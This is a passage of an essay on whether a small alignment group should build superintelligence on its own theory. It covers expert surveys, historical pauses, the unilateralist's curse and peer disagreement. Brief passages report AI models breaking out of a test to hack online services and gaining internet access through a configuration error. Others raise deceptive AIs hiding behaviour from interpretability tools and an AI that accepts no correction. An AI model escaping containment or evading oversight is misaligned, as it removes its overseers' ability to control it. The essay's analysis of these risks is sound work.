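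Alignment researchers know the field's vocabulary but still disagree. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reported that alignment researchers did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, or that current research covered the plausible approaches well. But they could predict fairly accurately which directions their colleagues thought promising, so they seem to know where they disagree.

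One disagreement, over whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, bears directly on CORAL's plan to validate its assumptions by inspecting small models. CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that tries to build compassion into AI systems, asked about this in an open poll on a web forum, and 84 percent said deceptive AIs will be able to. A panel of 14 invited researchers was split almost evenly, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. CaML cautions that its panel probably cares more about animal welfare than alignment researchers in general do, and 14 people is a very small sample. But if specialists don't agree on whether interpretability tools can be trusted, good results from those tools will not settle an argument about COSI.

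Other groups have found more agreement when they asked experts what to study. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists ranked research directions by importance and tractability. They put forecasting of AI capabilities first, and six of their top ten directions concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. Practical evaluation and monitoring ranked higher than theoretical work, which is not encouraging for a group that hopes many colleagues will take up its mathematics.

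The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* of May 2025 is a similar agreement. It came out of a meeting of about a hundred researchers and officials from several countries, including the United States and China. They sorted the open problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after release. The consensus covers only research priorities, so people who endorsed it could still disagree about whether anyone will solve the problems and whether to build superintelligence at all.

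The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experts as divided on the likelihood of losing control of AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and more than a hundred experts wrote it with the support of some thirty governments. Its purpose is to set out what researchers know and where they disagree, so it does not recommend policies, and it does not certify any alignment method as sufficient for superintelligence.

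A better procedure could shrink some of these differences. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method with 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts gave ratings and reasons, read each other's anonymous responses, and could revise their own. This is meant to remove disagreements that come from misunderstood definitions and leave the real ones. On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5 percent if organisations and governments continued their present practices. "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, so the figure isn't comparable with the extinction estimates above.

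No Delphi panel has assessed COSI, but the format would suit it because critics could learn whether they reject the definition of agency that Kosoy defends or something else under the same name. A panel would need experts who had already learned the theory, and there may not currently be enough of them.

### A ban until there is consensus

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released the Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Early signatories included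 Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, along with public figures as politically far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter later reported over 50,000 signatures.

The Statement therefore calls for agreement on safety and, separately, for public acceptance. It doesn't mention a theory, although researchers might need one to agree that a superintelligence would be safe. Requiring agreement before building suits Kosoy's approach quite well, because a theorist hopes to have the main evidence before the machine exists. Developers who rely on building a system and then correcting it would find the condition much harder to meet.

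The word "controllably" is a problem for COSI, however, because the design does not rely on the AI accepting correction. Researchers could conclude that a COSI system would faithfully pursue its user's values but that nobody could overrule it once it was running. The prohibition would then remain under the Statement's wording.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, opposed the Statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball called it counterproductive and silly, and said that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Ball later debated it with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, on the programme *Doom Debates*. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous.

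Ball has a point about the concrete version. The Statement doesn't specify who would decide when a broad consensus existed, or who would stop every company and government until then. Russell, whom Hardin quotes, defends the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That makes the principle sound modest, but a government would still need powers to inspect and prohibit to enforce it. Supporters can reasonably answer that a single sentence is meant to set an aim, and that laws and treaties have to supply the rest.

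Tegmark also claimed that experts want to ban the race to superintelligence, and many distinguished ones do. The AI Impacts figures suggest much less unity among researchers at large, although they come from a question about the general pace of AI, not superintelligence specifically. Fifty thousand signatures show support for waiting until scientists agree, but not how close scientists are to agreeing.

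Public opinion is not settled either. In the institute's own poll, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a Politico survey from the same month in which 48 percent favoured a pause, 31 percent wanted development to continue and 22 percent didn't know. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban developing superintelligence and that President Trump rejected the idea.

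Individual researchers have put similar conditions into their own plans. *How I’d like alignment to get done (as of 2024-10-18)* (2024) sets out nine steps towards a self-improving AI with human-friendly goals. The writer would first develop a theory of when systems start to improve themselves, then find a mathematical encoding of human values and look for some kind of proof that the encoding is acceptable. In step eight, the writer would publish the results and wait for political agreement on the encoding before switching the system on.

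The writer is "conflicted" about that step. Waiting would let suffering continue that the AI could prevent, but going ahead would force other people to live under an AI they had not chosen. In a reply to a commenter, the writer calls the step probably the hardest in the plan, even though the others might take decades. The plan doesn't cover what to do if a rival finishes first. In the same reply, the writer argues that if builders are racing, everyone has already failed, because nobody would have taken the time to align anything. Kosoy's conditions do cover this case, and she would stop waiting.

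### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Biologists once paused work on a promising technology while they worked out whether it was safe, and then agreed to continue. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus, for example, could escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they had assessed the dangers. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

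In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They decided that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments were too dangerous to do. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, was among those who objected to the restrictions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience and the feared epidemics did not occur.

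Less than a year after Berg's letter, the scientists at Asilomar agreed on what to do until they knew more about the risk, even though they disagreed about how large it was. Their agreement did not bind everyone outside the profession. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the planned work at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had examined it.

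Alignment researchers might copy the method, but their circumstances are harder. The biologists were a fairly small community, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Commercial genetic engineering had barely begun. The biologists could also start with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory and work up gradually. Alignment researchers may learn little from a weak AI about how a superintelligence would behave. A short pause also did little harm to any one laboratory, because its competitors had paused too.

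### Heritable genome editing, 2015 to 2026

The closest precedent for the Statement's double condition is in human embryo editing. In December 2015 the national academies of the United States, the Royal Society in Britain and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy with edited embryos until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

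They created no body to decide when society had reached a consensus and had no power to stop anyone. In February 2017 a committee of the US academies took a softer position. It thought clinical trials for serious diseases might be permissible one day, under strict oversight and with continuing public involvement, and it did not require societal consensus first.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not made them public. Researchers around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

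Another summit, in London in March 2023, concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being. In 2025 several professional bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium, while start-ups in the United States said they would work on editing embryos. In 2026, more than ten years after the first summit, there is still no broad societal consensus.

Nearly all scientists respected the condition, and governments could point to it when they tightened their laws, but it could not stop one determined man with a small team. A single defector would matter far more in AI. His experiment endangered the twins and their possible descendants, and a court could punish him afterwards, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might endanger everyone and leave no court to act.

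CORAL's case differs from He Jiankui's in two ways that make the comparison less damning. Kosoy has announced her conditions publicly and would act only to prevent a greater danger, while He Jiankui kept his work secret and had no competitor about to do something worse. But He Jiankui also believed his own judgement was good enough, and the summit had left that judgement to him.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

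During the Second World War, a few physicists on the atomic bomb project answered a question about humanity's survival without consulting anyone outside it. At a meeting in Berkeley in July 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off nuclear reactions in the air's nitrogen, which could spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe checked the calculation, found unjustified assumptions in it and concluded that a spreading reaction was practically impossible.

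The work continued, and the project tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the analysis a year later, in a secret report of August 1946 that outsiders could not read for decades. They argued that heated air would lose energy through radiation faster than the reactions could replace it, even if the reactions went as fast as seemed possible. They also wrote that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable.

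The physicists agreed because the question was narrow and they shared a well-tested theory of how hot matter radiates. Where they didn't know a reaction rate, they could assume the worst plausible value and check whether the fire would still go out. CORAL wants a similar argument, but nobody knows how to put an upper limit on the harm from a superintelligence that has misidentified its user. Critics of COSI also doubt its basic definitions, a kind of dispute the physicists didn't have.

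Secrecy was possible because the government controlled the project and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Because of that secrecy, the reviewers all worked for the programme they were reviewing. They were right on this question. But on 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb designed at Los Alamos, where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had done their work. The designers expected about 6 megatons, but the explosion reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

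## What should a group infer when other researchers disagree with it?

If researchers don't reach a consensus on COSI in time, CORAL will still know what some of them think of it. Most will never have learned the notation, but of the few who have studied the theory, some will have accepted it and others will still have doubts. CORAL has to decide how much these doubts should lower its own confidence. It also has to consider other groups that trust other theories just as sincerely, since one mistaken group is enough to harm everyone.

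### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which several well-meaning agents can each act alone. In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. They all want what is best for the world, and most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The most optimistic scientist has in effect made the decision for the whole group.

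Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did. The rabbits became one of the country's worst pests. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a team that synthesised and published the horsepox genome, although other researchers might have held back for biosecurity reasons.

The mathematics is short. Suppose N groups can each take the same action, whose true value to the world is V*. Nobody knows V*. Each group's estimate is V* plus a random error, and each group acts if its estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If the action is harmful, V* is negative, and a group acts wrongly when its error is larger than −V*. The probability of that is

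p = 1 − F(−V*)

Nobody acts only if all N groups avoid the mistake. If their errors are independent, this has probability F(−V*)^N, so the probability that at least one group acts is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose an action is worth −1, and each group estimates its value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A group wrongly acts if its error is larger than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that five groups all hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42 percent, so at least one acts 58 percent of the time. With ten groups, at least one acts 82 percent of the time. None of these groups is reckless or biased, and each is right 84 percent of the time.

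The opposite mistake, where nobody takes a worthwhile action, becomes very unlikely. If the action is worth +1, all five groups would have to be too pessimistic to act, and the chance of that is about one in 10,000.

Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. Bidders may be right on average about what an item is worth, but the one with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is usually too high.

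Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block an action. If five reviewers each had a veto over something worth +1, at least one of them would wrongly block it 58 percent of the time. Requiring CORAL to convince every critic would therefore be as biased against building as letting any group build on its own judgment is biased towards it. A majority vote avoids both problems. A majority of five independent groups would approve the harmful action in the example only about 3 percent of the time.

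### When groups share their errors

Real groups make correlated errors. Lundberg (2017) notes that people who judge the same question often share information, culture or ideology. The table gives the probability that at least one group takes the action worth −1, for different degrees of correlation between the groups' errors.

| Groups able to act | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
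|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

Correlation weakens the curse because extra groups add fewer new chances of a mistake, but it also makes agreement less reassuring. With a correlation of 0.5, a majority of five groups would approve the harmful action about 11 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent without correlation.

A bias that all the groups share is worse. If they all overrated the action by 1 on average, each would act half the time, and the chance that at least one of five would act would be 97 percent. A majority vote would also favor acting half the time.

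### How many groups could act on their own theory?

COSI has plenty of rivals, and assistance games are among the best known. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. John Wentworth hopes that a trained AI will form many of the same concepts as people, so that researchers can find its concept of human values and make that concept the AI's target. June Ku's MetaEthical AI would derive an ethical goal from formal models of people's brains. Tamsin Leake has proposed a mathematical goal based on what a person would answer after long reflection.

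Researchers who take one of these approaches seriously often think another would fail. In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, for example, Wyeth doubts that plans like Wentworth's avoid the central difficulty, because a capable misaligned system has an incentive to make its thoughts hard to read. He suspects that systems like Bengio's are less likely to interfere with their own training, but also much less useful.

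Suppose six groups, each with its own theory, had the means to build a superintelligence. If each had a 16 percent chance of wrongly going ahead and their errors were independent, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one would do so.

The model doesn't fit this case perfectly, because in the model an action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas COSI might work and Ku's theory might fail, or the reverse. But the group that goes ahead will still tend to be the one with the highest opinion of its own theory, and that opinion is more likely than the others to be too high. If the first superintelligence settles humanity's future, another group's better theory will not help.

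The theorists' errors are probably correlated too. Many of the theorists discuss their work on the same forums, and several of their theories depend on the assumption that people have values a machine can identify. If that assumption is wrong, all of those theories will fail.

Almost no theorists today have the resources to build a superintelligence, so their inaction isn't evidence of whether they would think it wise to build one. The large AI companies do have the resources, and they also rely on their own judgement of their methods.

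Theorists may also be biased in favour of their theories, since people tend to work for years only on ideas they already find promising. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, notes that optimism bias can make even a single agent likely to take a very harmful action. This problem is separate from the curse, and CORAL would face it even without rivals.

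### The principle of conformity

The proposed remedy is the principle of conformity. When several agents are able to act, each one who wants to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

**Deliberation.** Researchers who disagree can share their data and reasoning to try to reach agreement. CORAL already does some of this by publishing its work and inviting criticism. But people often still disagree after hearing all the arguments, and discussion can make their judgement worse. The legal scholar Sunstein (2005) explains that members of a group often keep quiet about what they know, either because other people's statements seem more informative or because they fear disapproval. The group may then amplify its early errors. With a theory as difficult as COSI, a few respected researchers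 might speak first, and everyone who had not worked through the mathematics might follow them.

**Discounting one's own estimate.** A sensible bidder in an auction offers less than their estimate of the item's value, because winning is a sign that they guessed too high. A group can similarly ask what building the AI would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. In one of the paper's examples, the true value is as likely to be positive as negative, and the agents' errors are about as large as the differences between good and bad actions. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four.

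*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* takes this reasoning further. Suppose five scientists each have an impression of whether publishing something would do good, and each impression is right 75 percent of the time. Since any one of them can publish it, a scientist's choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If everybody follows their own impression, that silence means the other four all have unfavourable impressions. A scientist with a favourable impression should then give publication less than a 4 percent chance of being good, and should stay silent.

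But if all five reason like this, they will all stay silent whatever they think, so their silence will carry no information. The stable solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, or about 15 percent of the time if there are 15 scientists. Even then, somebody would publish a harmful paper about 43 percent of the time, while a majority vote would make the wrong decision less than 2 percent of the time. So perfectly rational scientists can limit the curse without talking to each other, but voting works much better.

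An agent can keep its own opinion and still let the group decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards acting. More practical rules are to obey laws and institutions that prevent unilateral action, or to hold a majority vote and accept the result. If a vote is impossible, an agent should act only if it thinks a majority would have approved.

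Kosoy accepts part of this, since the moratorium she supports would be an institution of the right kind. Without a moratorium, she reserves the decision for CORAL, and the voting rules are meant for that situation.

Someone would have to decide who gets a vote. Counting only those who can act is simple, but it leaves out people who could have acquired the ability and chose not to because they thought the action was wrong. In AI this would seriously distort the result, because a vote among companies capable of building superintelligence would exclude every researcher who had refused on principle to help build one. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone affected, and excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result. The last rule would exclude the reckless rivals Kosoy has in mind, but it would also exclude CORAL unless CORAL promised to accept a vote against it.

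Outsiders may not know enough to vote well, so the 2013 version suggests imagining how they would vote if they had the relevant information. CORAL could imagine how most researchers would judge COSI after studying it for a year. But CORAL would be relying on its own guess, and people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. It would learn more from an actual vote by ten trained readers than from imagining how a thousand would vote.

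### The case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. The 2013 version also mentions that Galileo should perhaps have obeyed the Catholic Church under this principle, and calls that implication embarrassing.

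They offer several explanations. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. Past societies may have been so hostile to independent thought that the curse helped offset an even stronger bias towards conformity. Humanity may also have been lucky, because the many separate bets on science and innovation could amount to one large bet that happened to pay off.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that pressures to conform are still strong, and that people continue to punish dissenters, withhold money from them and defer to their own side. The essay also cites Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as beneficial unilateralists. It recommends that opponents of an action argue from its specific harms rather than from a general rule.

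The examples of Semmelweis, Galileo and Petrov give little support to building a superintelligence on a disputed theory, though trusting one's own judgment despite disagreement is good advice for most of life. Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands, and if he had been wrong, they would have wasted some time. If Galileo had been wrong, he would have published a mistaken book. Petrov, a Soviet officer, helped to prevent an irreversible act in 1983 when he judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The historical record also can't include a unilateral action that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to record it.

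One commenter on the essay thought the curse might be good "until it suddenly isn't", since inventions may now decide humanity's whole future. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same. That is a reasonable warning against panic, but earlier inventors did not expect their machines to become more capable than everyone who might want to stop them. A third commenter suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". On that advice, CORAL should keep developing and defending its unpopular theory, since that is where the mavericks have their best record, and let a wider group decide whether to build the AI.

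In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions usually manage the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should generally send it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Likewise, a market can benefit from entrepreneurs who are mostly wrong.

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where these protections are missing, which he says happens with small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three categories. His example of the first is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. CORAL would be in much the same position if its main reviewers were friends and collaborators. His argument is the best answer to the historical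 objection because it explains why the curse did limited damage in the past and why superintelligence could be different.

### If somebody else will act anyway

In the model, nothing happens if nobody acts, but in Kosoy's fourth condition a rival is about to finish an unaligned superintelligence. CORAL would then have to compare building with staying out. Building a system with serious risks could still be better than staying out. If so, the true value of building is positive, and it helps that many groups are able to do it. A critic therefore can't refute CORAL's case for building just by counting the groups that might act.

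The curse still applies to the estimate of that difference. CORAL could be wrong about its own theory, and it could also misjudge how soon its rivals will finish, whether their system will be unaligned, and whether they would agree to a pause. If its error about the theory and its error about rivals are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4. When building is actually worse than staying out by 1, a single group then goes ahead wrongly 24 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent if it makes only one of the errors. If five groups all make the same error about rivals because they read the same forecasts, at least one of them still goes ahead wrongly 55 percent of the time.

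A group is most likely to act when it is both very hopeful about its own theory and very afraid of its rivals. That fear can mislead, as it did Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist whom Bostrom and colleagues discuss. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. After the war began, he thought the Germans were probably working on one, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

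If CORAL stays out, the "somebody else" who builds next could be a careful group with a sounder theory than CORAL's. And if several careful groups start building because they fear a rival, they give each other more reason to fear one.

CORAL could still use the reasoning about silent colleagues. If other careful groups with their own theories have not built anything because they lack the money or the computers, CORAL can infer nothing from this. But if they could build, see the same rival approaching and still hold back, their restraint counts as a judgment against the kind of step CORAL is considering, and should lower CORAL's confidence a good deal.

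If a group really were the only one able to prevent a catastrophe, it could no longer presume that holding back is safe, because failing to act would be as serious a mistake as acting wrongly. The principle of conformity would then give it a reason to check its estimate against other people's, but no general reason for caution.

### Equal weight, or the evidence itself?

The group still has to decide how much that check should change its mind. Philosophers discuss this as a problem about epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly.

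In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out in their heads what each diner owes for a restaurant meal. One gets 43 dollars and the other gets 45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defended a general version of this position in the same year, now called the equal-weight view. Under this view, a person who finds that a peer disagrees should give the peer's judgement as much weight as their own. They should judge the peer's reliability from what they knew before the dispute, without counting the disagreement itself as evidence that the peer is less reliable.

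Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that the evidence matters more than how many people hold each view. If one person has assessed the evidence correctly and another has not, their disagreement gives the first person little reason to revise their view. Kelly later softened this position and accepted that a peer's opinion is itself some evidence, which people should weigh with everything else they know.

The two views can lead to different conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CORAL gives COSI a 90 percent chance of working and ten peers each give it 10 percent. A simple average of the eleven estimates is about 17 percent. On Kelly's view, CORAL could stay close to 90 percent if its proofs and experiments supported that figure. The simple average assumes that the ten critics reached their views independently. If nine of them had merely adopted the tenth's opinion, the ten should count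 as closer to one critic, and averaging CORAL's estimate with one critic's gives 50 percent.

Kelly's view fits mathematical proof well. If software has checked every step of a theorem, a hundred doubters should not make much difference. But a group that has misread its evidence feels just as sure as one that has read it correctly. Mochizuki and his critics, for example, each believe the other side has misunderstood. CORAL cannot find out whether it has misread its evidence just by following that evidence, and other competent people's opinions are one of the few checks it has.

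Giving other researchers' views equal weight is the better working rule for deciding whether to build when the dispute is about something nobody can prove, such as whether people have the kind of values COSI looks for. A group that followed this rule would sometimes decide not to build on a correct theory. But it could keep working on that theory, whereas a superintelligence built on a mistaken theory might leave no chance to correct the error.

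CORAL might be able to deny that its critics are peers. Elga thought people in complicated disputes often can. Someone who disagrees about one moral or political question usually disagrees about many related ones too, so neither side has much reason to think the other reliable. Disputes about alignment are similar. *Foom & Doom 2*, for example, argues that without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will be ruthless and indifferent to human life, and describes many researchers who focus on language models as bizarrely optimistic. Researchers with such different starting points will disagree about much more than COSI.

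In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two ideally rational people who begin with the same probabilities, and who know each other's conclusions, cannot keep disagreeing. Alignment researchers don't begin with the same probabilities, so CORAL can't infer from the theorem that either side is irrational.

But Elga's exception is dangerous for a group that wants to build, because any group could use it to dismiss all its critics as having the wrong picture of AI. Rival theorists could dismiss CORAL in the same way. A fairer test is whether a researcher would have counted as reliable before anyone knew their opinion of COSI. If CORAL would have treated a researcher's approval as good evidence, it should take that researcher's rejection equally seriously.

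### Who counts as a peer?

A researcher can be CORAL's peer on one part of the theory without being its peer on the rest. A learning theorist can be a peer on the proofs, for example, and a cognitive scientist can be one on the assumptions about people. Since very few people understand the whole theory, CORAL will learn more by collecting judgements on separate parts than by asking who accepts COSI as a whole.

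If a critic finds a specific flaw, CORAL can examine it directly, so the critic's qualifications and the number of people who agree are almost irrelevant. For example, averaging Kosoy's opinion of her failed conjecture with that of the reader who disproved it would have made no sense. One flaw of that kind in a finished theory would be enough to rule out building the AI if it affected how the AI identifies its user.

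A researcher who tried to follow the theory and gave up has not provided evidence that it is wrong, but the theory has had one fewer independent check. Suppose CORAL initially thinks its theory has a 50 percent chance of having no fatal flaws, and each competent reader would have a 30 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If three independent readers find nothing, the chance that the theory is sound rises to 74 percent. If ten find nothing, it rises to 97 percent. If everyone gives up halfway, it stays at 50 percent. Readers who learned the theory from Kosoy may overlook the same things she does, so their failure to find a flaw should count for less.

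People who can't follow the mathematics can still reasonably start with low expectations of a new theory, because small groups have often been convinced of ambitious theories that later failed. CORAL should start with the same low expectations and become more confident as proofs, tests and independent readers support its theory.

The hardest critic for CORAL to answer would be someone who understood the theory, found no specific error and still wasn't convinced. Wyeth, who worries about unnoticed philosophical confusions, may be close to this position. CORAL can't refute that worry by checking a step in a proof or dismiss it as ignorance. If several independent readers of this kind remained unconvinced after hearing CORAL's replies, CORAL should revise its view substantially towards theirs.

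Many people can judge at least as well as CORAL whether a rival is about to finish building a powerful AI. Kosoy and Appel's mathematics gives them no special insight into how fast the large companies are moving, and plenty of forecasters and engineers follow that more closely than they do. CORAL therefore has no good reason to prefer its own estimate on this question to the median of theirs.

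## Are other builders about to get there first, and could a small group overtake them?

Kosoy's fourth condition is met only if superintelligence is about to emerge, the projects building it refuse to coordinate on a pause, and their system is unaligned. CORAL would also have to be able to finish before them, a requirement she did not discuss in her comment. By December 2026 there was plenty of public evidence on all of these points.

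### How near is superintelligence?

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence in the strict sense, but politicians now use the word loosely. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that Americans had just invented "SI", his administration's preferred term for advanced AI (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*).

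The best reason to think a powerful AI may be near is that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems.

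OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is its first public model to reach the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement. As OpenAI defined it in 2025, a model at that level helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. AI has also contributed to at least one famous discovery. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, with help from a research version of Claude. The communities that maintain the proof-checking software Lean and its library say they have verified the proof.

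All of these tasks have answers that can be checked. Software can check a proof, and programmers can test code. Choosing a promising research direction and running an organisation for years are harder to score, so progress on them could be slower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that today's AI cannot build its own successor without human involvement, but may be able to in the near future.

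Progress may also become harder for outsiders to follow. OpenAI has published figures for how well its successive models predict text, and proposes this as a common measure of progress. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that nobody outside the company can verify the figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that they are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

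Forecasts vary enormously, partly because the questions differ. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, provided that science continued without major disruption. When asked about automating every occupation, which should be nearly the same thing, they gave an even chance by 2116. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research, and superintelligence follows around the end of 2027. Some of the contributors thought later dates more likely.

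Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects somebody to invent a different kind of algorithm that will, and guesses 5 to 25 years, adding "who knows really". About half the researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 similarly thought that even artificial general intelligence needed a fundamental breakthrough.

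Superintelligence within a few years is therefore a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that it is months away. If "about to emerge" means that a rival is close to finishing, Kosoy's condition did not hold in December 2026. A rival could still finish before CORAL, which may need more than a few years to develop its theory.

### Has anyone agreed to pause?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused some of its training, and paused again in September when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

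| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, but GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November |
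| Anthropic, November | Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model in research on later ones | 14 days per model, with safety work exempt |

Each company could end its own pause at any time, and none of these steps bound a competitor. OpenAI has ended its September pause. It first tightened its security, cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to escape, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describe.

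Anthropic's delay was still running in December, and Amodei said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a race that close, but it is a small fraction of the time CORAL would need to turn an informal specification into an algorithm, let alone test it.

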